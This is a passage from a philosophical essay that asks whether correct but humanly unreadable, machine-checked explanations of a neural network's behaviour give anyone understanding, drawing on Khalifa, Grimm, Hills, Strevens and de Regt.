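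Newman's philosophy students hear the same explanation and can see that it also applies to hang-gliders. Most of them couldn't calculate what would happen if the wing were twice as large, so they are not experts, but Newman thinks they understand why planes fly and his daughter doesn't. In his view, the students understand because they know how to get from the difference in pressure to the lift, and no set of facts can replace this know-how. He finds the same thing in logic classes, where a student can know that each line of a derivation follows from the one before, and which rule permits it, without seeing why it follows.

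Khalifa answers that the students do know more facts. They know that a difference in pressure also explains why hang-gliders fly, and they probably know in more detail how the pressure produces lift. This part of his reply isn't very convincing, because Newman could tell his daughter these facts too, and she could memorise them and still not know how to answer when he asked about a kind of aircraft he hadn't mentioned.

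Khalifa's other reply is better. He says that the students' extra ability is identifying the cause that planes and hang-gliders have in common. Finding causes that hold across many cases is a normal part of judging explanations, so a theory of how people know explanations should already include it. Emily Sullivan defends a similar view in *Understanding: not know-how*, arguing that the abilities involved in understanding, such as drawing conclusions and answering questions, are the same kind found in ordinary knowledge of facts.

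This reply concedes a good deal to Newman, because it accepts that an ability separates the students from the daughter. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether that ability counts as part of knowing an explanation. Newman's theory is that understanding consists in making the inferences that connect one's beliefs, and Khalifa suggests that it could be a "friendly elaboration" of his own.

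The daughter has minimal understanding by the standards of Khalifa's later book, because she correctly believes that the difference in pressure explains why planes fly. She is still far from the ideal, and in most conversations it would be false to say that she understands. But she can say what the explanation is and she believes it, which matters for unreadable accounts.

### Trusting the checker

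Suppose an engineer has a file containing account C. The checker has accepted the proof, and the engineer can see that it guarantees nearly all of the model's measured performance and is far shorter than a brute-force proof. This is good evidence that the proof depends on a correct explanation. But even if we grant that the engineer knows the file contains one, it doesn't follow that the engineer knows the explanation.

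A detective who knows that the murderer's name is in a sealed envelope knows that somebody did it and where to find out who, but not who did it. Similarly, the engineer knows that some q explains the model's behaviour, but not which q. On the received view, understanding requires knowing of a particular q that it explains the behaviour.

Giving the explanation a name doesn't close this gap. If "Q" stands for whatever explanation is in the file, the engineer knows that Q explains the model's behaviour. This knowledge seems to have the right form, but it is like knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without being able to say what it states. Khalifa's early wording doesn't clearly exclude such knowledge, because it requires knowing "that the explanans is true", where the explanans is the statement that does the explaining. However, it also requires knowing how that statement is linked to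 what it explains, and Khalifa goes on to describe understanding as broad and detailed knowledge about an explanation. The engineer can't describe any link and, if asked why the model behaves as it does, can only answer "for the reason in the file".

Relying on a checker resembles relying on an expert, which Khalifa discusses in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* (2013) using an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Nero comes home to find his house on fire and asks a firefighter what caused it. The firefighter correctly tells him that it was a faulty breaker box. Nero is lucky to have asked a real firefighter, because many people nearby are dressed as firefighters for a costume party and would have given him a false answer. Pritchard thinks that Nero understands why his house burned down but doesn't know why, because he got the right answer by luck. Khalifa replies that nothing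 in the story shows that Nero can tell a good explanation from a bad one, so it is doubtful that he understands.

Khalifa then separates the ability to judge experts from the ability to judge explanations. Tommy can always tell real firefighters from fake ones, but he would believe any explanation a real one gave him. Mira can't tell the firefighters apart, but she can tell whether an explanation of the fire is correct, whoever offers it. Khalifa thinks Mira clearly understands and that it is at least an open question whether Tommy does.

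The engineer who trusts a reliable checker is like Tommy, but worse off. Tommy has at least heard about the breaker box, so he can tell his neighbours what caused the fire and have the wiring replaced. The engineer is like someone whose firefighter identified the cause but recorded it in a report that nobody can read.

In another way, the engineer is like Mira. Given ten unreadable proofs from unknown sources, the engineer could run the checker on all of them, compare their lengths and guarantees, and choose the best. The engineer would then have considered, compared and chosen among rivals, and the result might be very safe, but the engineer still couldn't say anything about how the model works. Being good at selecting explanations is therefore not enough for understanding if one can do it without learning what they are. Khalifa can accept this, because he holds that a person must have at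 least minimal understanding to understand better than someone else. Careful comparison makes a person's grasp of an explanation more scientific, but only if the person already has the explanation.

The file doesn't give the engineer even minimal understanding, because the engineer has no belief about what the explanation is. But the engineer probably had minimal understanding already, since anyone who works with a language model believes, correctly, that its training is part of the reason it behaves as it does. Minimal understanding of a network is so easy to get that it is more useful to ask whether the file improves on it. The file does so only by showing that a compact explanation exists.

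### Explanations too long to believe

If account C is unreadable only because of its length, the engineer could open the file and start learning the explanation. But knowing something requires believing it, and it isn't obvious that anyone can believe an explanation with a billion steps.

We can believe things we have never thought about. Most people believed that 5,000,012 is more than 7 before they read this sentence. They would have agreed immediately if asked, because it follows so easily from other things they believe. In contrast, to believe the billionth step of a proof, a person would have to read it, or trust someone or something that had.

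A person reading one step a second, without sleep, would need about 13 months for the 34 million operations in account B, about 32 years for a billion steps, and more than four million years for account A. Reading a billion steps is just about conceivable, but the reader would forget nearly all of them and mostly remember that each had seemed correct. Much like the engineer, they would know that the explanation is correct without being able to say what it is, but they would be trusting their own memory instead of a checker.

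A team could divide account C among its members so that someone knew each part. But the received view requires one person who knows that q explains p, and each member would know only a fragment of q. Höhl observes that Khalifa, like the other theorists she discusses, treats understanding as primarily an achievement of individuals. One could add that a team can know things that none of its members knows, but this claim would need its own defence.

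The idea that understanding comes in degrees is more helpful here, because a person can learn something from account C without knowing all of it. Khalifa lets readers think of the nexus as a body of explanatory information rather than a set of separate explanations. Someone who learned one chapter would have some of this information and understand the model a little better. On this view, the length of account C doesn't prevent understanding, but it limits how well anyone can understand the model.

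How severe the limit is depends on how the explanation is organised. Account B is also too long for anyone to remember in full, but a reader can learn from a few ideas what all of its operations are for. Understanding depends on the importance of what a person grasps as well as the amount, so this reader misses little except detail. If account C consists of millions of separate facts, none much more important than the rest, a lifetime of reading would cover only a small part of it. Knowing that part might be enough for us to say that the reader understands the model if the aim is to correct one unwanted behaviour, but not if the aim is to certify that the model will never do anything dangerous.

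If account C depends throughout on an alien concept, a person can't learn even the first part of it. They could memorise the sentences and trust that they are true, but couldn't believe what they state. Newman considers a similar objection to his own example, that his daughter doesn't really know the explanation because she doesn't fully have the concept of pressure. He answers that even someone who has all the concepts in an explanation can fail to see how its parts fit together. That is a reasonable defence of his example, but it doesn't help a reader who lacks the concepts and would know less about the model than his four-year-old daughter knows about planes.

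Scientists have to understand their theories, models and graphs before they can use them to understand the world, and Ylikoski criticises Khalifa for neglecting this. It matters for unreadable accounts, because a person who can't interpret a proof can't learn from it what explains the model's behaviour. Ylikoski thinks, probably rightly, that Khalifa's view has room for this point.

On Khalifa's account, then, unreadability is a problem only because it stops people from knowing the explanation. He doesn't require the explanation to be intelligible in any further sense, and he rejects de Regt's reasons for thinking that understanding involves a skill that knowledge leaves out. If someone with an enormous memory knew all of account C and how its parts were related, and had good grounds for preferring it to its rivals, that person would understand the model very well. The received view doesn't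 require the knower to be human. But it does require a knower, and a file doesn't count as one, so nobody gains understanding from a correct explanation that nobody knows, even if everyone knows where to find it.

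## What it takes to grasp an explanation

Many philosophers would say that someone who knew every step of account C, and had good reason to believe each one, might still not understand the model. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) starts from what he calls the simple view, that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. He thinks philosophers now know a good deal about explanation but that grasp is still a mystery, and he uses an example of two students to argue that grasp can't just be knowledge.

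### Two students

The first example comes from biology, where models of animal populations usually assume that each member of a group is equally likely to mate with any other. Real animals often mate with their neighbours, so these models underestimate inbreeding and genetic drift (the random changes that can eliminate a gene variant). Biologists often keep the assumption and correct for the error by replacing the actual population with a smaller "effective population". They do the same when few males breed. For example, a herd with 10 breeding males and 90 breeding females loses variants about as fast as an idealised herd of 36. There are many formulas for effective population, and the right one depends on how the species lives and what the biologist wants to explain.

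Strevens imagines a student who memorizes the formulas and the conditions for using each, and who can correctly calculate how fast variants will disappear. Having learned the method from a competent teacher, the student also knows that the resulting explanation is right. But the student has no idea why the model needs any number other than the actual size of the herd.

The other student is learning Newton's laws and has to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, so another force must move it sideways. That force comes from the slope, which pushes back at right angles to its surface when the block presses on it. If the block weighs 10 newtons and the slope is at 30 degrees, the slope pushes with about 8.7 newtons, and the two forces add up to 5 newtons pointing down the slope. Beginners struggle with this because the slope doesn't seem to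 be doing anything. The student has learned to draw the slope's force correctly in this standard problem, but would omit or misplace such a force in a new situation.

Someone who equates understanding with knowledge could reply that the students know too little. The biology student, for instance, could still learn why the formulas work. Strevens answers that a student might learn this by rote too, and recite the definition of effective population without being able to use it.

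Generalizing from cases like Newman's logic student, Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that accepting steps of a proof on a teacher's word does not amount to grasping the proof, no matter how many steps a person accepts. If he is right, even a person who accepted and remembered every step of account C might understand the model no better than an engineer who had only seen the checker's verdict.

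### Anticipating what would change

Grimm nevertheless thinks that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Both require truth, and he argues that luck can spoil both. In one example, a blacksmith likes to heat his anvil until a chestnut on it is about to burst, then touch the chestnut with his hammer at that moment. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer actually breaks the chestnut. A visitor concludes that the hammer broke it. She is right, but on any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm thinks she neither knows nor understands why it broke.

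Grimm argues in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* that understanding differs from other knowledge in what the person knows. A person who understands sees how one thing depends on another. Someone who trusts a calculator can know that 207 plus 86 must be 293 without seeing why it must. In the same way, someone can know that one thing happened because of another without seeing how the first depends on the second.

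Psychologists draw such dependences as causal maps, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In a map of a gas cooker heating a pan of water, one arrow runs from the position of the dial to the flow of gas, and two more run from the flow of gas to the temperature of the water and the speed of the gas meter. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, says that memorising this map isn't enough to understand the cooker. The items on the map can take different values, so a person who understands the cooker must be able to anticipate how changing one value would affect the others.

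Turning the dial down reduces the gas flow, which cools the water and slows the meter. Dropping ice into the pan also cools the water but doesn't change the meter's speed, because no arrow runs from the water to anything else. A person who had only noticed that hot water and a fast meter go together might expect the ice to slow the meter.

This kind of grasp comes in degrees. According to Grimm, a cook chopping onions understands why his eyes are watering if he can see that they wouldn't water without the onions. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds in onions understands it better, and can say which other vegetables would have the same effect.

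A reader of account B can predict the effects of many changes to the small network. If the input is 40, 40, 40 and 41, the 41 gets about 3.4 times the attention of each 40, so it just outweighs all three together. If that factor were only 1.1, even two 40s would outweigh the 41, and the network would probably answer 40. Account A lists what the network does with every input, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the effect of changing that factor.

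If account C is too long to read in full, a reader could grasp some of its dependences but couldn't anticipate how a change on one page would affect millions of other pages. Like Khalifa, Grimm suspects that how much someone must grasp to count as understanding depends on the context. Someone who has 40% of a structure right might count as understanding it at a cocktail party but not in an exam.

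A person can partly grasp an explanation even when it uses an alien concept. Suppose the model tracks a property of text that nobody can identify, and an experimenter finds that strengthening the corresponding pattern in the model's activity makes it refuse more requests. The experimenter has grasped a real dependence, much as the cook has with the onions, since Grimm doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism. But the experimenter can't predict which texts will activate the pattern, and so understands its effects better than its causes.

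### Controlling the inferences

Alison Hills describes the missing ability as cognitive control. Grimm discusses her example of a person who accepts on good authority that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering that modern farming causes, but who has no idea what to say about eating fish or animals raised in better conditions. Hills thinks this person knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people who understand can "manipulate" the relationship between a reason and what it supports. They can give the explanation themselves, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

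Hills's requirement overlaps heavily with Grimm's, because anyone who can say what would happen if things were different is drawing inferences of this kind. They disagree about luck, with Hills agreeing with Pritchard that someone in Nero's position can understand why a house burned down without knowing why. This disagreement matters little for account C, since the checker makes it very unlikely that the proof is right by luck. Khalifa would again say that the abilities Hills describes are not specific to understanding.

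A person reading the very long version of account C could control the inferences on one page. But if a premise changed, the reader couldn't tell whether the final conclusion still followed without working through everything that depended on that premise.

A reader can gain cognitive control more easily when the obstacle is an alien concept, at least if control only requires handling the statements in the proof. Suppose the proof contains the rule that the model refuses any request that scores above 3 for property F. A reader with no idea what F is can still infer that a request scoring 5 will be refused, and that changing the request to score 2 might prevent this, much as a logic student manipulates letters. Hills could reply that the reader must also be able to deal with new requests, and can't, because they don't know which ones have property F. That reply makes the ability to recognise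 F essential, and Strevens requires only that ability.

### Recognising what an explanation mentions

For Strevens, grasping a property is being able to recognise instances of it, and grasping an explanation is being able to recognise its components and the structure that connects them. Recognition needn't involve the senses, since a person can recognise that 41 is prime or that there is a black hole at the centre of the galaxy. A person's grasp improves as they recognise instances more accurately and in a wider variety of cases. Strevens thinks the biology student understands less than an expert because the student can determine the effective population in only a few textbook cases, while the expert can do it in almost any.

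A person can grasp a property without being able to define it. Dog owners can usually follow an explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell, although few could say what makes an animal a dog. They also don't need to be able to do anything with the property beyond recognizing it. A child who has just learned what a prime number is may only be able to check whether a number is prime, yet Strevens thinks the child knows exactly what primes are. On a view like Hills's, the child's grasp would be weaker, because being able to reason with a concept counts as much as being able to tell what it applies to.

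Strevens has to restrict his theory to rule out recognition by rote. Suppose mathematicians call a number a "thrime" if it is a prime between 15 and 30. They tell a beginner only that the word names some mathematical property and that the numbers with this property are 17, 19, 23 and 29. The beginner can recognise every thrime but hardly grasps what a thrime is. According to Strevens, this is because the beginner uses the word to think about the property and the list to recognise it, and the two have almost nothing to do with each other. He therefore counts recognition as grasp only if the same knowledge and abilities let a person both think about a property and recognise it.

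He also separates grasp from the safety that knowledge requires of a belief. Grasp requires direct familiarity with the subject, which he calls perspicacity, and he thinks a person can have safety without perspicacity or perspicacity without safety. He doesn't defend this claim at length, but it fits the case of the checker well. When the checker accepts account C, our belief that the proof is correct becomes safer, but we don't become more familiar with what the proof is about.

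If account C is merely long, a reader can recognise every property it mentions but can't grasp the structure that connects them. Strevens has so far worked out his theory mainly for simple properties, so it is less clear what recognising a structure with millions of parts would involve. If the proof depends on an alien concept, the reader can't grasp even the components, unless they can use an instrument to recognise them.

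### Recognition with instruments

Strevens allows instruments, since nobody could grasp a gene or a subatomic particle without them, but he doesn't think that recognizing something with an instrument always amounts to grasping it. After the Second World War, particle physicists had more photographs of particle tracks than they could inspect, so they hired people called scanners to help. Scanners learned to pick out the track of a proton very reliably, but most knew no physics, and Strevens thinks this skill gave them hardly any grasp of what a proton is. He requires that recognition work without help from other knowers, and the scanners had no idea how to produce the photographs. They were like someone who can find the trilobites in a collection because each one has a label.

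A person with a microscope is in a better position, even if they know no optics. They can point it at small things whose shape they already know, see that it magnifies them, and then use it to recognise bacteria. They don't need to own a microscope, as long as they could work out how to use one if they found it. Strevens is inclined to treat eyes and ears as detectors of the same general kind, which people know how to use from infancy.

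Suppose a program turns on a light whenever a particular feature of a language model is active, and no person can tell from a text whether the light will come on. An engineer who only watches the light is like a scanner. A more skilled engineer could find the pattern in the model's activations and write the program herself. She can pick out texts with the property the feature tracks as reliably as the model can, without another person's help.

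The restriction that excludes the thrime case doesn't clearly exclude this engineer. She thinks of the property as whatever activates the pattern and recognises it by measuring the pattern, so she uses the same knowledge to think of the property and to recognise it. Strevens's theory therefore seems to imply that she has a good grasp of a property that she can't describe and can't find in a text without running the model. This is hard to believe, and a critic could use it as an objection.

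Strevens could respond that the engineer is getting help, because the model recognises the property and she only reads off the result. This response works if the model is a knower, since she is then relying on its labels and doesn't grasp the property. If the model is only an instrument, she is more like the person with the microscope. She can check that her program measures the pattern correctly but, unlike that person, she has no familiar examples of the property on which to test whether the model detects it correctly.

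### Whether only humans can grasp

None of the three accounts restricts grasp to humans, and Grimm argues that infants and some animals have it. In experiments by the psychologist Susan Carey and her colleagues, infants between 7 and 10 months old saw a beanbag fly out from behind a screen. When the screen was gone, they looked longer if nobody was there than if somebody was. Grimm takes this to show that they had inferred a person threw the beanbag. He also cites experiments in which rats distinguished between one event causing another and two events sharing a cause, and in which crows were warier after seeing a stick move with nobody there to move it.

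Looking time is an indirect measure of what an infant has inferred, and surprise alone doesn't show that an infant could answer many questions about what would happen if conditions were different. But Grimm's argument requires only that some creatures can grasp a dependence without being able to describe it, and the animal experiments make this reasonably plausible. Hills's account is harder for animals to satisfy, since giving an explanation seems to require language. That requirement wouldn't exclude a machine that uses language. Strevens's account also leaves room for machines, because it gives no special status to biological senses.

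All three accounts presuppose a mind that represents the thing explained, and they leave open whether a machine could have one. The program that checked account C would fail their tests even if it had a mind. It accepts one step after another, and Grimm says this can never add up to grasp. It can reject an altered proof, but it can't work out how the model would behave if the altered step were true, or tell whether a new text has any of the properties in the proof. An AI system that found the proof and used it to predict the model's behaviour in new circumstances would come much closer to passing.

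### Passing understanding on

If a machine grasped account C, people might hope it could tell them why the model behaves as it does. Many philosophers doubt that understanding can be passed on by telling, and *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) tries to answer several of them. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, observed that a schoolchild can know on authority that certain statements prove a theorem, but has to see for himself how they fit together. Linda Zagzebski argues that a good teacher can only recreate the conditions in which a student might come to understand. Hills argues that understanding is an ability, and people rarely learn abilities such as swimming from a textbook.

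In reply, Boyd (2015), in *Testifying Understanding*, argues that some understanding is easy enough to get just by being told. Suppose a spectator asks why a baseball pitcher deliberately let a batter go to first base, and is told that this batter is very good and the next one is poor. A spectator who knows the game will understand immediately, but one who knows nothing about baseball may not follow. Boyd therefore distinguishes what is easy for everyone from what is easy for a particular listener.

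Grimm's examples are even more ordinary. If someone asks why you are late and you answer "traffic", they understand. When a loudspeaker at Paddington station announced that a passenger's illness had delayed the train, everyone on the platform understood the delay. He compares difficult cases to giving someone a corkscrew in pieces, where the more they have to assemble, the less it seems that you have given them a corkscrew.

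The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Grimm still accepts that listeners must see the connection for themselves and that no speaker can guarantee they will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others have pointed out that nobody can believe something for another person either, yet people still pass on knowledge. "Traffic" works as an explanation because the listener already knows how traffic affects journeys and needs only one more fact.

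If Burnyeat and Zagzebski are right, neither a machine nor a human teacher can give people understanding directly, but a machine could still choose examples and ask questions that help people reach it. If Boyd and Grimm are right, a machine can sometimes give understanding directly, but only to people who have the background to take it in. It could break a very long account into pieces that people easily understand, but they would still have to put millions of pieces together. Telling people about an alien concept would be like saying "traffic" to someone who had never heard of roads and couldn't learn what they were.

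It is also unclear whether a speaker has to understand what it explains. Boyd assumes for the sake of argument that it does, which would mean that a machine without understanding cannot pass any on. But he is sympathetic to Jennifer Lackey's view that listeners learn from a speaker's words rather than from the speaker's state of mind. The Paddington announcement seems to support her, because the passengers would have understood the delay just as well if the voice had been automated. A critic could reply that some member of staff would still have understood the delay, and the automated voice would only have relayed that understanding. There is no such person in the case of account C. If Lackey is right, however, people could learn from a machine why a model behaves as it does, even if no human or machine had understood it before them.

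## Understanding as the skilled use of an intelligible theory

Grimm, Hills and Strevens start with an explanation and ask how a mind must relate to it. Henk de Regt starts earlier, with the theory that scientists use to build the explanation. He and Dennis Dieks proposed this approach in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003), and he developed it in his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*.

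According to the book, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and doesn't contradict itself. Scientists can weigh the values of fit and consistency differently from case to case. But de Regt thinks every scientific explanation must have both to some degree, according to Khalifa's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

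De Regt defines intelligibility as the value that scientists place on the qualities of a theory that help them use it. These qualities might include simplicity, a picture of what is going on, or an appeal to causes. A quality only helps people who have the right skills, so a theory can be intelligible to one group of scientists but not to another.

Scientists need skill to apply a theory to a real system. The general theory of quantum mechanics, for example, doesn't directly describe a real hydrogen atom, so a physicist first has to build a simplified model of the atom, deciding what to leave out and what to approximate. De Regt thinks scientists learn this judgement through training and practice, and that no set of rules could replace it.

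He also offers a test, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without doing exact calculations. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), he said that a remark about understanding in Werner Heisenberg's paper on the uncertainty relations inspired the test.

### Heating a gas

The kinetic theory of gases, one of de Regt's historical cases, treats a gas as a huge number of molecules that fly about and hit the walls of their container. The pressure is the combined effect of these hits. The University of Calgary's *The Kinetic-Molecular Theory Explains the Behavior of Gases, Part I* explains that heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container makes its molecules move faster on average, so they hit the walls more often and with more force, and the pressure rises.

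A student who reasons like this has recognised a consequence of the theory without calculating anything. The student can work out in the same way that squeezing the gas into a smaller vessel raises the pressure, because the molecules reach the walls sooner. The calculation can come afterwards. If every molecule moves twice as fast, it hits the walls twice as often and twice as hard, so the pressure is four times as great. The absolute temperature is proportional to the square of the speed, so it is also four times as great, and the pressure has risen in proportion to the temperature.

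Some problems take more skill. Warming air by one degree takes about 1.42 times as much heat if the air is free to expand as it does if the volume is fixed. To derive this ratio from the kinetic theory, a physicist must first decide what the molecules are like. If a molecule can store energy in *f* independent ways, the ratio is (*f* + 2)/*f*. In 1856 August Krönig assumed that molecules could only move from place to place. Movement in three directions gives *f* = 3, so his model gave 5/3, or 1.67. Ludwig Boltzmann later pictured the molecules as dumbbells that can also spin in two ways, which gives 7/5, or 1.40.

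Before doing this calculation, a physicist who knows the theory well can tell how Krönig's model has to change. Air that is free to expand needs extra heat because it does work by pushing outwards. That extra heat is a smaller share of the total if the molecules take up more energy, so a ratio below 1.67 suggests that they have more ways of storing energy than Krönig's model allows.

A person can pass de Regt's test with much less. Someone who has never heard of molecules, but knows the law that pressure rises with temperature, can also see that heating the vessel will raise the pressure. Insa Lawler points out in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility* that the test commits de Regt to saying that a mere correlation can provide understanding. Lawler suggests that recognising consequences is a sign that a theory is intelligible, rather than a condition that makes it so, which would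 let de Regt avoid the commitment.

### How theories become intelligible

Physicists have often changed their minds about which theories are intelligible. In Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation, published in 1687, the sun pulls on the planets across empty space. Many of his contemporaries thought that bodies could act on one another only by contact, and Newton himself called unaided action at a distance an absurdity. Later generations used his theory without this worry.

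A similar dispute broke out over quantum mechanics. Heisenberg's 1925 version, matrix mechanics, related quantities that physicists could measure, such as the frequencies of the light an atom emits, but gave no picture of the atom. Most physicists found it very hard to use, and even deriving the spectrum of hydrogen was extremely complicated. Erwin Schrödinger complained that it was unintelligible and developed wave mechanics, which gave the hydrogen spectrum quite easily. He believed that people can understand only what they can picture in space and time.

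De Regt disagrees, arguing in *Spacetime visualisation and the intelligibility of physical theories* that pictures help make a theory intelligible but that scientists can do without them. Schrödinger's own theory is good evidence for this. His waves exist in a space with three dimensions for every particle, so ten electrons need thirty. Nobody can picture that, but physicists learned to work with it.

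Scientists also invent new tools. In the late 1940s Richard Feynman introduced diagrams that simplify calculations about particles. The diagrams don't depict physical processes, and at first physicists were confused about how to use them. They learned largely by working with people who already knew how, and within some years the diagrams were widely used.

The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach thought that changes like these came only from people getting used to a theory. De Regt told Brain Inspired that he partly agrees, but that understanding a concept means being able to do something with it. He had often come across the word "pathway" in biology, for example, without really understanding the idea. Similarly, an engineer might become familiar with the name "property F" after reading a thousand machine-written proofs and still be unable to use the concept.

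### Predicting what an altered network would do

A researcher who has studied account B can make predictions much like the physicist's. Suppose someone reverses the small network's attention, so that a number's share shrinks by a factor of 3.4, instead of growing, each time the number increases by one. The network still copies whichever number gets the most attention, so it should now output the smallest. Given 12, 40, 41 and 30, it should answer 12.

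The researcher can also foresee, without doing a calculation or running the network, that the change will make a rare problem common. The network copies numbers below about 7 unreliably. This hardly mattered before, but in the altered network one such number is enough to cause trouble. By a short calculation, the share of inputs at risk rises from about 0.01% to about 37%.

These predictions might be wrong, since some of the noise in the network could matter more after the change. But De Regt's test doesn't require certainty, and the simple picture of a gas also becomes unreliable when the gas is about to turn into a liquid.

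It is less clear that account B rests on a theory. Khalifa complains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that de Regt never explains what it takes for an explanation to be "based on" a theory, except that scientists needn't derive it from the theory. Neural networks have no established theory comparable to the kinetic theory of gases, but account B does draw on general principles, such as that attention heads select information from some places in the input and copy it to others. De Regt allows that psychology and sociology provide understanding although they have only "loosely circumscribed theoretical principles", so he could presumably say the same of interpretability. He and Victor Gijsbers later extended his view from theories to models and diagrams, which makes account B easier to include.

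Account A doesn't help anyone make such predictions. Its reader would have to run the altered network to find out what it would do, which is exact calculation.

De Regt compares theories with an imaginary oracle that always predicts correctly but never reveals how. He thinks scientists would also want to grasp how the predictions come about. (Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, thinks her field already faces a trade-off between prediction and understanding.) Account A differs from the oracle in that anyone can inspect each multiplication, but it is no better at helping people form expectations about a case it doesn't list.

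De Regt presents the test as a sufficient condition for intelligibility, so, as Lawler notes, failing it doesn't show that a theory is unintelligible, although de Regt sometimes writes as if it did. The case against account A therefore has to rest on de Regt's general definition, under which an intelligible theory has qualities that help scientists use it to build explanations. Account A seems to have no such qualities, whatever the scientists' training. It is a list of separate results, and a skilled reader can do little more with it than an unskilled one.

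### Whether people could learn to use account C

Account C would be unintelligible to today's researchers, but it might not always be. De Regt counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can use it in at least one of its representations, and the proof in the file is only one way to represent account C. Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics are mathematically equivalent, yet most physicists found wave mechanics much easier to use. A new notation might similarly let researchers foresee the consequences of a proof they could never read through. There is some reason to hope for this, since account C is compact only because it relies on structure in the model, and a good notation could make that structure easier to see.

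The hope is weaker if the structure consists of millions of separate facts. Physicists can predict how a gas will behave because a few principles apply to all its molecules. In a language model, the effect of changing one component might depend on thousands of others that no one could safely ignore. Training people better wouldn't give them enough memory to keep track of all those components.

A large laboratory might divide the work by assigning a specialist to each part of the model. This seems to be in the spirit of De Regt's account, which is mainly concerned with the understanding that scientific communities have. However, Lawler observes that De Regt doesn't say how many members of a community need access to an explanation. The specialists could predict many local effects, but someone would still have to combine their predictions to say what the whole model would do. If no human could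 do this and the laboratory had to use a computer, it would be relying on something close to an oracle.

If account C depends on an alien concept, people can't fully learn to use it. They might still learn to use part of it, such as the rule about which scores for property F make the model refuse a request. They could then recognise what follows from that rule without exact calculation. But de Regt requires scientists to recognise *characteristic* consequences, and the most important ones would surely include which requests score highly.

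Researchers would find it hard to tell an alien concept from one that was just unfamiliar. Schrödinger was confident that human minds couldn't do without pictures in space and time, but physicists soon managed without them. So if a concept baffles today's researchers, that is weak evidence that it will baffle their successors. But people invented all the theories in de Regt's history, so that history can't show that people could learn to use any theory a machine might produce.

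### Whether skill adds anything to knowledge

Khalifa argued in 2012 that de Regt's theory adds nothing to an ordinary account of knowing an explanation. One of his targets was de Regt's discussion of Hempel, who treated explanations as deductions. Even if de Regt is right that scientists need skill in deduction to understand such an explanation, Khalifa asks, "do we really need a theory of understanding to tell us that?" He argued that de Regt had given no reason to think anything would be lost by treating understanding as just knowledge, though he didn't claim to have shown that it is.

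De Regt has since replied with the example of a student who correctly says that the greenhouse effect causes global warming, but can't say how or what follows from it in particular cases. De Regt thinks the student knows the cause but doesn't understand. The example is much like Newman's story about his daughter and the aeroplane, and Khalifa can answer it the same way, by saying the student knows too little about how the cause works.

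De Regt's more distinctive argument is that science aims at correct explanations and scientists need intelligible theories to construct them, so science needs intelligible theories. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khalifa questions whether explanation is an aim of science in its own right. Some empiricists think explanations have scientific value only as a means of getting the observations right.

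Account C casts doubt on the other premise, because it is a correct explanation that no scientist constructed. De Regt could reply that the AI system that found it must have had something like an intelligible theory of its own. He told Brain Inspired that this needs further research and that he hesitates to say machines have real understanding, although he and his colleagues are designing tests for it.

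De Regt could also reply that scientists need the same skills to use an explanation. This seems more promising, but it is a different argument. Lawler complains that de Regt conflates what people need to acquire understanding with what understanding consists in. The distinction matters little while scientists construct their own explanations, because anyone who can build a model of a gas can usually predict what the gas will do. When a machine constructs the explanation, scientists no longer need the skill of building it, and de Regt has to show that the skill of using it is part of understanding.

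Khalifa and De Regt disagree most clearly about the imaginary person with an enormous memory who knows all of account C and has good grounds for accepting it. On Khalifa's view, this person understands the model very well. De Regt would also ask whether they could anticipate the effects of a change without working through the proof line by line. If they couldn't, it seems reasonable to say that they lack something, though Khalifa could describe what is missing as knowledge of how the parts of the explanation are related.

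Khalifa has become more conciliatory, and in *Should Friends and Frenemies of Understanding be Friends?* (2023) he proposes combining his account with de Regt's. He thinks de Regt's is better on how scientists come to consider possible explanations, and his own is better on how they compare them.

### Huygens and Newton

Some critics think de Regt requires too much. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens rejected Newton's theory of gravitation because he believed nature works like a machine, with bodies pushing on one another, and he couldn't comprehend a force that acts across empty space. But he followed Newton's mathematics and could discuss the theory's consequences in detail. If Huygens found the theory unintelligible, de Regt seems committed to saying that Huygens couldn't use it to understand anything, which is hard to believe.

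De Regt answered on Brain Inspired that Huygens had the skills to use the theory but couldn't accept that nature was as it described. In De Regt's terms, the theory was scientifically intelligible to Huygens but metaphysically unintelligible, and his account of understanding requires only scientific intelligibility, which is about use. He adds that the two kinds of intelligibility can affect each other, since Huygens's picture of nature also helped him develop new theories of his own.

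This is a good reply, and it applies to neural networks too. Researchers may find it bizarre that a network does clock arithmetic by combining rotations, but the explanation is still intelligible because they can use it to predict what the network will do.

Other critics think de Regt requires too little. Trained physicists have an excellent feel for the consequences of quantum mechanics, so the theory passes his test. But the textbook version leaves it unclear what quantum systems are made of and what happens when someone measures them. These critics think a physicist could use the theory very skillfully and still lack the deeper understanding that Albert Einstein wanted.

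Khalifa raises a related worry in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that a story invented to fit the facts could be easy to use, consistent and in agreement with observation. De Regt accepts that false theories can provide understanding. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, and he thinks this theory gave them some understanding, though less than the oxygen theory later did. If he is right, a false but usable theory of a language model could give researchers some understanding of it, while account C, which is correct, gave them none.

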